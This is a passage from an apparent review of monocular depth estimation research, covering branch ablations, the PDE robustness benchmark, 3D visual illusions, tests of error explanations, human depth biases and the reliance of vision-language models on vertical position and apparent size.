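| Blue-yellow | 0.128 | 0.352 | 2.295 | 26% |
| Red-green | 0.134 | 0.225 | 1.401 | 23% |
| Light-dark | 0.139 | 0.244 | 1.683 | 24% |

With all four branches, AbsRel was 0.121. R-MSFM6, the ordinary network whose design the branches follow, had a lower AbsRel of 0.112 in the study of texture and shape bias, so the separation seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat.

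Ul Abidin and colleagues conclude that the coarse-fine branch contributes most, but the blue-yellow branch ranks slightly higher by mean absolute change. The calculated weights are also nearly equal, so applying them hardly differs from taking a plain average.

Removing a branch is a poor way to measure what it adds. If all four branches predicted the same map and had equal weights, removing one without adjusting the other weights would lower the combined inverse depth by 25%, even though no information would be lost. The published relative changes, between 22.5% and 37.9%, are not far from that, so they may reflect the size of each branch's output as much as its usefulness.

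The weights are weak evidence of which depth cues the network uses, because each component can carry several cues at once. A car's outline may be visible in both the fine detail and the colour differences, with the same vertical position and apparent size in both. Ul Abidin and colleagues note that the components are not complete geometric depth cues. Testing whether the coarse-fine branch relies on vertical position would require pasting cars into its input at the wrong size or position, as in the 2019 experiment.

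We also cannot tell from the weights how much an ordinary network relies on colour and how much on brightness. Each branch had to learn to predict depth from its own component, whereas an ordinary network receives all the components together and can ignore what it does not need. The blue-yellow branch, trained alone, was nearly as accurate as the full network, so blue-yellow differences contain plenty of information about depth. Yet when van Dijk and de Croon removed all colour from KITTI images, MonoDepth's AbsRel rose by only 5%.

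## Current models when camera, materials or surroundings change

Masks and probes don't show what a current model's depth map depends on. To find out, researchers have to change a scene and run the model again, as van Dijk and de Croon did with their pasted cars. Nugent, Wu and colleagues did this with nine recent models in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They rendered 3D scenes, so they could change a chair's material or turn the camera without pasting anything, and they knew the true depth of every pixel.

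### Twelve changes to a rendered scene

The researchers named their benchmark Procedural Depth Evaluation (PDE). Its scenes come from Infinigen, a program that builds rooms and natural landscapes from randomised code, and none of the nine models had trained on Infinigen scenes. The main object in each of the 38 scenes is a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. The researchers applied 12 kinds of change with up to 60 settings each, which gave 13,693 variations.

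The three camera changes are a roll, a pan or tilt, and a dolly zoom, in which the focal length changes while the camera moves forward or back to keep the object about the same size in the image. Other changes give the object or the whole scene a new material, alter the lighting, or rotate, move, resize or deform the object. In the occlusion test, a cage hides 10 to 40% of the object, and the last change puts the object against an unusual background.

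Nugent and colleagues calculated three scores for each model. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the predicted depth for the original scene, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> the predictions for its N variations, and g<sub>i</sub> the true depth in each case. Δ is an ordinary error measure such as AbsRel.

**Average error = Σ Δ(p<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>) / (N + 1)**

**Accuracy instability = Σ (Δ(p<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>) − average error)² / N**

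**Self-inconsistency = Σ Δ(p<sub>i</sub>, p<sub>0</sub>)² / N**

The first two sums include the original scene, and the third covers only the variations. Instability measures how much the size of the error varies, while self-inconsistency measures how much the prediction varies. If a model predicts that a flat cabinet door bulges outwards, then predicts an equally deep dent after a change of material, the error is about the same both times. Instability is therefore close to zero, but self-inconsistency is high. Self-inconsistency makes sense only when the object's true depth map stays the same, apart from a rotation or a change of scale.

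The table gives AbsRel results averaged over models. The first two columns of numbers cover all nine models. The last two cover only ZoeDepth, UniDepth V2, Metric3D V2, Depth Pro and MoGe, because the researchers did not calculate these scores for models whose output has an unknown shift.

| Change | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency | Instability, scale fitted but no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
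| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 | – | 1.17 |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 | 1.64 |
| Object deformation | 1.68 | 0.40 | – | 1.05 |
| New materials, whole scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 | – | 1.08 |
| Occlusion | 1.97 | 0.35 | – | 0.93 |
| New material, object only | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.16 |
| Object rotation | 1.74 | 0.31 | – | 0.88 |
| Object translation | 1.75 | 0.26 | – | 1.07 |
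| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| Object resizing | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Nugent and colleagues do not state the units of the errors, but they must be percentages, because on average 80% of the pixels were within 2.8% of the true depth. The formula for instability gives a variance, but the values are probably standard deviations, because they report the instability of another error measure in centimetres rather than square centimetres.

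### What upset the models most

Changes to the camera were among the hardest for the models, even though rolling the camera only rotates the image and leaves every depth unchanged. Depth Pro and UniDepth V2 had nearly the same average error under roll, 1.70% and 1.71%, but Depth Pro was much less stable, with an instability of 0.50 compared with 0.32. In one rotated image of a fish, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of the body was closest to the camera, when the head was actually closest. This sensitivity fits Tang and colleagues' finding that most photographs in a large public collection are nearly level, although the PDE experiment did not examine the models' training data.

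Swapping materials keeps the geometry and lighting the same, so it comes close to isolating the effect of texture, which the stylized street images could not do. Surface appearance clearly influenced the output. When every material in the scene changed, the five models' predictions differed from their originals by 2.04, compared with 1.44 when the lighting changed. But the average error was no higher than for most other changes, so strange combinations such as a chair made of floor tiles altered the predictions without making them much worse overall. Depth Anything V2 was the most stable when all the materials changed, which Nugent and colleagues suggest may be due to its large training set of real photographs labelled by another model.

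Changes in lighting had little effect, even though they produced strong shadows. In 2019, MonoDepth failed to detect a fridge that cast no shadow. If a current model had similarly merged a chair into the floor, the chair's predicted shape would have been badly wrong. The low instability therefore suggests that this rarely happened. This evidence is indirect, because none of the lighting changes was designed to remove the dark line where an object meets the ground.

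Occlusion caused larger errors. In one image, Depth Anything V2 predicted that the seat of a chair behind many thin bars was nearly vertical, though it got the shape right with fewer bars. Some of the error in all these tests comes from blurred edges, where a model predicts depths between those of the object and the background. When the researchers ignored pixels near the object's outline, UniDepth V2 and MoGe came closer to Depth Pro's accuracy. Depth Pro's lead is therefore partly due to its sharper edges, which have little to do with how a model judges distance.

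### Scores that measure shape more than distance

Before scoring an object, Nugent and colleagues fitted the scale and shift using only that object's pixels. This removes most of the information about how far away the model placed it.

Suppose three points on a chair are 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 metres away, and a model predicts 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4 metres. AbsRel is 63% without alignment and 1.6% with a fitted scale alone. With a fitted scale and shift it is zero, because subtracting 2 metres from each prediction gives the true distances. The main results use a fitted scale and shift, so a model could place every chair 2 metres too far away and still get a perfect score.

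The low instability for object translation means an object's predicted shape stayed fairly stable as the object moved. It does not show whether the object's predicted position changed by the right distance.

Which changes look hardest also depends on the alignment. For the five models in the last column, dolly zoom was the hardest with a fitted scale and shift, with an instability of 0.50, against 0.39 for roll and 0.38 for new materials throughout the scene. With only a fitted scale, new materials were the hardest at 1.77, followed by roll at 1.64 and dolly zoom at 1.17. A fitted shift can hide errors in how deep an object is relative to its distance, and new materials seem to have caused many such errors.

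The same ratio makes a dolly zoom informative about cues. A chair 0.8 metres deep whose front is 2 metres away has its back 1.4 times as far away as its front. If the camera retreats to 4 metres and the focal length doubles, the front looks the same size, but the back is only 1.2 times as far away as the front. A model that does not know the focal length therefore cannot use the front's apparent size to tell the two distances apart, and has to rely on perspective or the surroundings. Scores that kept the object's distance would have shown how well it does this.

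### The resizing test and apparent size

Object resizing had almost the least effect of all the changes. Nugent and colleagues enlarged the object and moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels as before. For example, a chair 1 metre tall and 3 metres away might become a chair 1.5 metres tall and 4.5 metres away. Because the object's apparent size never changed, the test cannot show that current models ignore apparent size.

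The object's vertical position in the image stays the same too. If the chair stays on the floor, the camera has to rise by the same factor of 1.5 to keep the chair's pixels unchanged, so the chair's feet remain equally far below the horizon. Only the surroundings look different. A model that relies on the usual size of a chair would still estimate 3 metres, while one that compares the chair with the rest of the room might estimate 4.5. Aligning the predictions on the chair alone would give both models the same score. The test therefore shows that an object's recovered shape depends little on its surroundings, but it doesn't show how the models estimate its distance.

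A test that sets position against size, like the pasted-car experiment, would answer that question, but a search found no such test on depth networks from 2025 or 2026. Two recent experiments, *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), put these cues in conflict with the true depth order, but they test models that answer questions about images in words. The closest evidence for a depth network with varied training data remains Mortimer and Wünsche's 2023 test of DPT-Hybrid, whose depth estimates did not rise when a car was made smaller but still touched the ground at the same point.

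Such a test would be straightforward with rendered scenes. Experimenters could keep the camera still and enlarge a chair by a factor of 1.5 without moving the point where its feet touch the floor. If the chair is 3 metres away, a model that relies on the usual size of chairs would place it at 2 metres, while one that relies on the contact point would still place it at 3. They would have to fit the scale of the predicted depths on the rest of the room, so that the fit doesn't hide an error in the chair's distance. Repeating the test with the feet hidden would show whether a model can use size when the contact point isn't visible.

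### Unusual backgrounds and odd shapes

Nugent and colleagues also placed chairs in scenes where they do not belong, such as underwater, without changing the chair's pose relative to the camera. They compared Depth Pro, UniDepth V2 and MoGe on the ordinary and unusual scenes and describe the models as fairly robust to these changes, but they show the results only in a scatter plot, without averages. The finding again applies only to the chair's estimated shape, because a strange background could have changed its estimated distance without affecting the score.

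Odd shapes caused proportionally larger errors than odd backgrounds. The researchers made desks and cabinets with geometry that would not occur in real furniture, including a desk with a bump. Depth Pro predicted the bump, although not its exact size. UniDepth V2 predicted a mostly flat surface, as one would expect from a model that relies heavily on the usual shape of desks. This is only one example, but it shows that two models with similar average errors can differ in how much they rely on an object's usual shape rather than its shape in the image.

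### Flat pictures of deep scenes

A picture on a wall creates a stronger conflict between an object and its context. The perspective and shading inside the picture suggest a deep scene, while the frame and surrounding wall suggest a flat surface. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested which cues prevail. Its test set has 617 frames from 72 real scenes containing painted walls or floors, printed pictures, and screens playing videos. A laser depth camera recorded the true depth.

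The table compares networks that receive one image with networks that receive more than one view. Nguyen and colleagues, who later used the same test set, say the scores cover only the illusion regions.

| Network | Input | AbsRel | AbsRel with added scale and shift alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, metric version | One image | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Metric3D | One image | 0.34 | 0.17 |
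| Depth Pro | One image | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 0.25 | – |
| VGGT | Several views | 0.13 | – |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 0.04 | – |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 0.03 | – |

Alignment removed between half and two thirds of the single-image networks' error, so much of it came from a wrong overall scale or offset, which the pictures may not have caused. The remaining error was still at least twice that of the best stereo networks. StereoAnything did worse than the other stereo networks, with an AbsRel of 0.11. Yao and colleagues do not make clear whether they fine-tuned the stereo networks on their own illusions, which would have made the comparison unfair, but Nguyen and colleagues list the networks as not fine-tuned.

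Stereo networks have an advantage here because a flat surface produces a simple pattern of disparity, whatever its surface depicts. A plane in space satisfies aX + bY + cZ = e, where X, Y and Z are a point's coordinates relative to the camera. The point appears at x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z, and its disparity is d = fB / Z for two cameras B metres apart. Multiplying the plane's equation by f / Z gives

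**ax + by + cf = e · d / B**

Disparity changes at a constant rate across the image of any flat surface. Matching a painting of a deep hole between two views therefore gives a constant rate, as it would for a bare wall, even though the perspective in the painting suggests depth.

Yao and colleagues used this fact to produce training data. They ran Depth Anything V2 on web videos of illusions and found that its output was completely wrong in the illusion regions. They then fitted a plane to the disparities of the real surface next to each illusion and extended that plane across the picture. They did not need to know the focal length or the distance between the cameras.

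DUSt3R and VGGT did worse than most of the stereo networks, even though they also use several views. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. If they are right, these cues can override conflicting evidence from another view. However, they did not publish separately aligned scores for these two networks, so some of the gap could be due to scale.

Pictorial cues often outweighed evidence that the surface was flat, but these results do not show which cue was responsible. A painted street combines linear perspective, shading, familiar objects and a texture gradient, and Yao and colleagues do not report scores by type of illusion. They also did not test the same walls and floors without pictures, which would have shown how much error to expect on an ordinary surface. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced a smaller, similar test set of 26 scenes in which flat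 patterns depict holes in walls and floors or objects behind a transparent surface.

### How much the surroundings help

Depth Anything V2 predicted the painted road as flat only when the image showed the whole street, which suggests that surroundings can correct an illusion. Nguyen and colleagues tested this more widely by taking four random crops around the illusion in each of their 468 photographs. Every version of Depth Anything that they plotted generally produced stronger false relief in the crop than in the same area of the full view. They also noticed that when one version trained for outdoor scenes was not misled by an illusion, it often seemed to rely on features at the side of the image, such as the horizon or a kerb.

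Part of the difference could come from the method. Cropping enlarges the painting in the network's input, which may bring out finer false detail. Enlarging the full-view depth map to match the crop can also smooth out its relief and lower its score. Cropping the photos less tightly, or shrinking the crops before running the network, would help separate these effects from the loss of context.

Comparisons between models are also uncertain. The score measures how sharply the output bends, and by the equation above, a flat surface has no bends in a disparity map. But depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so a correct depth map of a flat road does bend. If Nguyen and colleagues did not convert all the outputs to disparity, the score would penalise some models even for correct predictions. This makes it hard to interpret the scores of 649 for Depth Pro and 995 for the large version of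 Depth Anything V2.

They then fine-tuned that version of Depth Anything V2 to predict the annotated illusions as flat while keeping its original predictions elsewhere. Its score fell to 59, close to the 54 they measured on edited photos with no illusion. The lower score is weak evidence on its own, because the training penalised the same kind of bending that the score measures. But on Yao and colleagues' test set, which has measured depth, AbsRel also fell from 0.14 to 0.03, as low as the best stereo networks.

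Single images contained enough information to recognise most of these surfaces as flat, but the original model's depth map did not depend strongly enough on that information. The fine-tuned model may have learned to give more weight to the frame and the surrounding surface, or it may have learned to flatten anything that looks like street art. Both test sets contain only illusions, so either strategy would score well on them. Testing the model on photographs of both real and painted holes would distinguish the two strategies, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested real potholes or kerbs.

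### Testing explanations for errors

Ali and colleagues tested how often people can correctly explain an error in a depth map by looking at the image. Besides missing texture, described earlier, they considered four possible causes: object boundaries, thin objects, reflections and poor lighting.

Researchers ran eight models, including three sizes of Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro, Marigold and DPT-Hybrid, on indoor images from three datasets. A pixel failed if its aligned depth was off by more than a factor of 1.25, and each connected group of at least 25 failing pixels counted as a region. Depth Anything V2 Small, the model they examined most closely, had 6,325 such regions in 654 NYU test images. A small statistical model then used measurements such as contrast and the share of depth edges to label each region with a cause, or left it unlabelled if no cause fitted well enough. A fixed rule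 identified poor lighting.

Some labels agreed well with existing annotations, but this agreement could be misleading. On NYU, the label model gave a true boundary region a higher boundary score than another region 85% of the time (chance is 50%), but the share of depth-edge pixels in the region did equally well on its own. Most errors in regions labelled as boundaries were also very small shifts in position. Only 34% of the failing pixels there still failed when a matching depth prediction within two pixels counted as correct.

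The reflection label scored 83% and 82% on the same measure on two real datasets, but only 39% on rendered images. The explanation was itself based on a shortcut, because the label relied mainly on gaps in the depth sensor's readings. These gaps often occur near mirrors and windows but do not exist in rendered scenes.

Five people also judged the causes of 300 regions without seeing the labels. Three of them were authors of the paper, and the other two joined after a first analysis. The labels matched the raters' consensus 22% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

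**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The kappa was 0.05, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced a match about 18% of the time. The result shows that looking at a failed region is an unreliable way to find its cause. It does not show that the raters were right and the labels wrong, because the raters also agreed only modestly with one another.

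The most direct test was to edit the supposed cause out of the image and run the model again. Ali and colleagues did this with Depth Anything V2 Small and compared each edited region with a control region of similar size, depth and initial error that did not carry the label. The table gives the average change in AbsRel, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Supposed cause | Edit | Labelled regions | Control regions |
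|---|---|---|---|
| Object boundary | Enlarge the input by 1.5 | −0.015 | −0.006 |
| Thin object | Enlarge the input by 1.5 | −0.012 | −0.008 |
| Poor lighting | Brighten the region | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Lack of texture | Add texture | −0.018 | −0.033 |

Only the boundary regions improved reliably more than their controls. Ali and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they changed how they chose the controls after an earlier test found no effect.

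All four edits reduced the error in the labelled regions, so without control regions each edit would have seemed to confirm its explanation. Adding texture, for example, reduced the error in regions labelled as textureless, but on average it reduced the error even more in the other regions. Almost any edit is likely to bring some improvement, because the researchers had selected regions where the model was doing badly, and a new prediction for such a region will often be closer to the truth.

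Explanations based on depth cues need the same kind of check. Suppose a model overestimates the distance to a car on a hill, and a researcher suspects that it relied on vertical position. If moving the car to a flat road reduces the error, that only weakly supports the explanation. The researcher would also have to edit images of cars that the model misplaced by a similar amount for other reasons, and show that those errors shrink less.

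Even a well-supported explanation may not lead to a fix. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 Small with extra weight on boundary regions, its AbsRel on boundary pixels in new images was 0.113, compared with 0.093 when they gave the same extra weight to randomly placed regions. The model had improved on boundaries in its training images, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones.

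## The same cues in people and in vision-language models

People looking at a photograph face the same ambiguity as a depth network, and so do vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a question and reply in words. Experiments on both help show whether only depth networks rely on vertical position.

### Height and size in human vision

For a person standing on flat ground, the position formula becomes a rule about angles. If the eyes are Y metres above the ground and an object's base lies at an angle α below eye level, the object's distance is

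**Z = Y / tan α**

With eyes 1.6 metres up, the base of an object 6 metres away is 14.9 degrees below eye level. Ooi, Wu and He (2001), in *Distance Determined by the Angular Declination Below the Horizon*, used prisms to increase this angle. If people judge distance from the angle, a prism that adds 5 degrees should make the object seem 4.4 metres away, and participants did underestimate distances. After adapting to the prisms and taking them off, they overestimated distances because their sense of eye level had shifted downwards.

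People could judge an object's depth in a picture from either its height in the frame or its distance from the horizon. In *Vertical Position as a Cue to Pictorial Depth*, Gardner, Austerweil and Palmer (2010) separated the two cues using drawings of a simple room. When both floor and ceiling were visible, only distance from the horizon affected which object people judged to be farther away. When the drawing showed only one of the two surfaces, some people wrongly relied on height in the frame.

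People also use apparent size, at least when they have few other cues. In *Judging an Unfamiliar Object's Distance from Its Retinal Image Size*, Sousa, Brenner and Smeets (2011) presented virtual cubes in complete darkness. Most participants judged smaller cubes to be farther away, although they could not know the cubes' true size.

### How people misjudge distances in photographs

Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared people with depth networks directly in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*. They asked people online to estimate the distance in metres to eight marked points in each of NYU's 654 test photographs, four points at a time. They excluded participants whose answers were far from the group average, which left 742 of 898 participants and about 19 answers per point.

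The typical error was large, at 1.26 metres, but people tended to make the same errors. To measure this, Kubota and Fukiage repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and averaged the answers in each. They then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well the two halves agree beyond what the true depth explains:

**r₁₂·g = (r₁₂ − r₁g · r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))**

The halves correlated at 0.895 with each other (r₁₂) and at 0.674 with the true depth (r₁g and r₂g), which gives a partial correlation of 0.81. The partial correlation would be about zero if the two halves' errors were unrelated.

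The researchers then separated the errors into several components. Across all images, people compressed depth, and the curve that best fitted their answers was

**judged distance = 2.37 · z<sup>0.543</sup> − 0.81**

where z is the true depth. By this formula, people judge a point 2 metres away to be at 2.6 metres and a point 8 metres away to be at 6.5. For each image, the researchers then fitted

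**judged distance = a<sub>z</sub> · z<sup>γ</sup> + a<sub>x</sub> · p<sub>x</sub> + a<sub>y</sub> · p<sub>y</sub> + b**

where γ is the exponent for compression, and p<sub>x</sub> and p<sub>y</sub> give the point's position in the image on a scale from −1 to 1. The shear terms a<sub>x</sub> and a<sub>y</sub> capture errors that grow steadily across or down the picture.

The table compares the human averages with the 31 networks that output depth in metres. The third column shows how well the two halves of the participants agreed on each component's variation between images.

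| Component | People | Agreement between people | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, γ | 0.543 | – | Mostly below 1, but weaker compression |
| Scale, a<sub>z</sub> | 1.14 | 0.40 | Mostly above 1 |
| Shift, b | 1.26 | 0.44 | Mostly negative |
| Horizontal shear, a<sub>x</sub> | −0.01 | 0.58 | Close to zero for most |
| Vertical shear, a<sub>y</sub> | −2.03 | 0.45 | Slightly negative for most, positive for some trained on KITTI |
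| Remaining error | 0.19 m | 0.43 | Similar for networks trained on NYU, larger for those trained on KITTI |

The vertical shear means that people judged lower points to be closer. For two points at the same true depth, one at the top of the photo and one at the bottom, the predicted difference in judged distance is 2 × 2.03, or about 4 metres. We would expect this bias if people applied a rule for the floor to the whole picture. The rule is wrong for ceilings, where points higher in the image are nearer, and ceilings were among the surfaces on which both people and networks made large errors.

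The fit explains 98.5% of the variance in people's answers, but this figure overstates how well the fit describes human vision. The fit uses four parameters for eight points, so it would explain around 40% of the variation within each image even if the answers were random. Kubota and Fukiage acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The average shear over 654 images is much more reliable than the value for any one image.

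### What a weak vertical shear means

Most networks had a far smaller vertical shear than people, but this does not show that they relied less on vertical position. Shear measures an error that remains after accounting for the true depth. A network that applied the position formula perfectly would use vertical position for every estimate and have no shear.

Depth estimates from earlier networks trained on KITTI's street scenes followed the vertical position of pasted cars, yet some KITTI-trained networks tested on NYU's indoor scenes had a shear in the opposite direction to people's. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that this comes from applying a network trained on streets to rooms.

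The networks' vertical shear tended to be stronger in the same images as people's, but the correlation was well below the 0.45 found between one half of the participants and the other. For overall errors, most networks had a partial correlation with human judgements of between 0.15 and 0.2, and the highest was about 0.4, compared with 0.81 between people. Among the networks that output metres, the average was 0.42 between two networks and 0.19 between a network and people.

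Kubota and Fukiage also checked which of two points people judged to be closer, and people got 25.4% of these pairs wrong. Once the researchers allowed for the fitted errors, only 3.5% of pairs remained unexplained, fewer than for any of the 31 networks. They conclude that people perceive depth order very accurately apart from these distortions. However, the fit includes the point's position in the image, so someone who judged distance purely by vertical position would leave no pairs unexplained.

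### Are more accurate networks more like people?

In this first study, more accurate networks made more human-like errors, at least when the researchers compared the error components separately. For the error left after fitting, the rank correlation between a network's inaccuracy and its similarity to people was −0.84. There was no clear relation for overall errors in metres.

In the December 2025 follow-up, *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage added street scenes and collected new human judgements at 16 points in each of 652 KITTI and 654 NYU images. After screening, 1,547 participants remained for KITTI and 1,483 for NYU. The researchers aligned the scale and shift of both human and network estimates in every image before comparing their errors.

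People again agreed closely with one another. Their similarity was 0.94 on KITTI and 0.96 on NYU after a correction for splitting the participants in half. Most of the 69 networks resembled people to some extent, but always less than people resembled one another. The most human-like networks had intermediate accuracy on both datasets. The most accurate ones made errors similar to one another's but different from people's. They also reproduced some human errors more consistently than they reproduced the human tendency to place lower parts of the image closer.

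The two studies are compatible because a rank correlation measures only the overall trend. Suppose three networks, ordered from least to most accurate, have scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for similarity to people. The rank correlation between accuracy and similarity is 0.5, although the middle network is the most similar to people. Kubota and Fukiage had noticed a slight rise and fall of this kind in the overall errors of the first study. The follow-up also measured similarity differently, within each image and after alignment, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

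How closely a network's errors resembled people's also depended on the images. Across networks, the correlation between similarity scores on KITTI (streets) and NYU (rooms) was only 0.28, so a network that made human-like errors in rooms often did not do so in streets.

Even a close resemblance would not prove that a network used the same cues as people. People and networks both compress large distances, but Kubota and Fukiage suggest that the causes may differ. People may assume that things are fairly near when the evidence is poor. A network may compress distances because its training loss gives little weight to errors at long range, as it does when the network learns to predict disparity. In the follow-up, Kubota and Fukiage therefore recommend testing further by making controlled changes to individual cues. A shared tendency to place low points too near could also have different causes,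 such as vertical position in people and the appearance of floors in a network.

### Vertical position in vision-language models

Several researchers have made such controlled changes for VLMs. *Why Far Looks Up* first sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks of real photographs. In one of them, EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in the image for 80.9% of the questions and clearly lower for only 10.7%, so a model could score well by always choosing the higher object as the farther one. The VLM Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was clearly lower.

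Real photographs mix this cue with others, so the experimenters also rendered a square tunnel, 2 metres wide and 2 metres high, with one object at each of two depths. They moved each object around the floor, walls and ceiling in 16 steps, which changed its position in the image but not its depth. They made 3,072 images and asked whether one object was nearer or farther than the other, using four wordings of a yes-or-no question.

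In a second set of tunnel images, the farther object grew from 0.1 to 0.3 units while the nearer one shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, so by the end the farther object looked larger.

The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the correct answer, where guessing would score 0.5. "Fine-tuned" means the experimenters trained the model further on 2 million spatial questions. RoboRefer is a version of NVILA that other developers trained on more than 20 million.

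| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower | Farther object much smaller | Farther object much larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 | 0.507 | 0.515 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Molmo-7B, fine-tuned | 0.703 | 0.630 | 0.888 | 0.643 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, fine-tuned | 0.875 | 0.749 | 0.895 | 0.689 |
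| RoboRefer-2B | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.743 |

Every model did better when the farther object was higher. On the tunnel's ceiling, farther objects appear lower in the image but still closer to the horizon, so the problem was height in the image rather than distance from the horizon. Gardner and colleagues had found that people in a similar situation used distance from the horizon and ignored height in the image.

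Apparent size also affected the fine-tuned models, more strongly than vertical position did. This does not show that size is the stronger cue in general, because the experimenters varied it over a wide range and the two cues have no common unit. Fine-tuning increased the effect of size for both Molmo and NVILA, partly because both performed little better than chance beforehand, and a model that is guessing cannot show much reliance on any cue. For the same reason, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's nearly equal scores in the last two columns do not show that it was unaffected by size.

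Some commercial models' scores on the vertical-position images are percentages of correct answers, so they are not comparable with the scores in the table. By default, GPT-5.2 got 67.3% right when the farther object was higher and 55.2% when it was lower. With reasoning switched on, those scores rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.5% right when the farther object was higher and 93.3% when it was lower. VLMs therefore do not always depend strongly on vertical position.

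### How the models represent height and distance

The same experimenters looked for a link between height and distance in the models' internal features. They swapped the two objects in a question, for example from "Is A above or below B?" to "Is B above or below A?", and recorded how the features changed. Averaging these changes over many images gave one direction for each of the relations above, below, far and close. If μ is the average direction, their index is

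**¼ [cos(μ<sub>above</sub>, μ<sub>far</sub>) + cos(μ<sub>below</sub>, μ<sub>close</sub>) − cos(μ<sub>above</sub>, μ<sub>close</sub>) − cos(μ<sub>below</sub>, μ<sub>far</sub>)]**

The index is 1 if "above" and "far" point in the same direction and "below" and "close" both point in the opposite direction. It is 0 if height and distance are unrelated. The fine-tuned NVILA scored 0.550. RoboRefer, which did better when the farther object was lower, scored 0.362.

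The index measures how closely a model's features link height with distance. Across model families, it is a less reliable guide to how much a model's answers depend on height. The original Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.457, lower than the fine-tuned NVILA, but its accuracy fell by 0.416 when the farther object was moved from higher to lower, while NVILA's fell by 0.126.

### Conflicting cues and answers that ignore depth

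The tunnel tests varied one cue while others remained. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, the experimenters balanced the second cue when testing the first. They rendered pairs of simple shapes in a room, between 2.5 and 7 metres from the camera and at least 1 metre apart in depth, and asked 11 models which was closer. They made 500 scenes for each of four conditions:

- **Consistent:** the closer object is larger and lower in the image.
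- **Size conflict:** the closer object is smaller, and both are at nearly the same height in the image.
- **Vertical conflict:** the closer object is higher, and both have nearly the same apparent size.
- **Decorrelated:** neither size nor vertical position predicts which object is closer.

They also selected pairs of objects from real indoor photographs with measured depth, although they could not control the other cues in those photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

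| Model | Rendered, consistent | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, vertical conflict | Photos, consistent | Photos, size conflict | Photos, vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
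| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

Both conflicts reduced accuracy sharply in the rendered scenes. LLaVA-OneVision chose the lower but farther object in 92.6% of vertical-conflict scenes, so it was following the misleading cue rather than guessing. The vertical conflict caused the larger drop in eight of the 11 models. Larger models were not consistently better. Gradually enlarging the farther object while holding the depths fixed made the models steadily more likely to choose it as closer.

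In everyday photographs, vertical position is a more useful depth cue than apparent size. When two objects differed clearly in vertical position, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time. When they differed clearly in apparent size, the larger one was closer only 58.1% of the time. This may explain why most models relied more on vertical position, but the experimenters did not test this by changing the training data.

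The rendered scenes are unusually hard to judge. Depth, apparent size and position vary independently, so many of the objects must float above the floor, and simple shapes have no familiar size. Because size and vertical position are misleading or uninformative, a model has to rely on cues such as haze, the light on the camera and the surrounding room. People might also misjudge some of these scenes. The smaller drops on real photographs probably better indicate how often the models would be wrong in practice.

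### Features that contain the right answer

The wrong answers did not mean that depth information was missing from the models. The experimenters averaged a model's features over each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe on the decorrelated scenes to predict which object was closer. If c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the averages for objects A and B, and v is the direction that the probe learned, then

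**z = v · (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>)**

is positive when A should be closer and negative when B should be. On the rendered vertical conflicts, the sign of z was right for 99.0% of images with Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's answer was right for only 42.8%. On real vertical conflicts, replacing the photo with a grey image reduced the accuracy of z from 82.6% to 40.3%, so it depended on what was in the picture.

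The experimenters then intervened on the features themselves. They shifted A's features along v and B's in the opposite direction when z favoured A, and reversed both shifts when z favoured B. This strengthened whichever depth order the probe had found, correct or not, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

On the rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 50.2% of size conflicts and 42.8% of vertical conflicts correctly before the intervention, and 90.8% and 71.4% with it. Shifting the features in random directions had almost no effect. The model could therefore use this depth information, but normally gave it too little weight when another cue disagreed.

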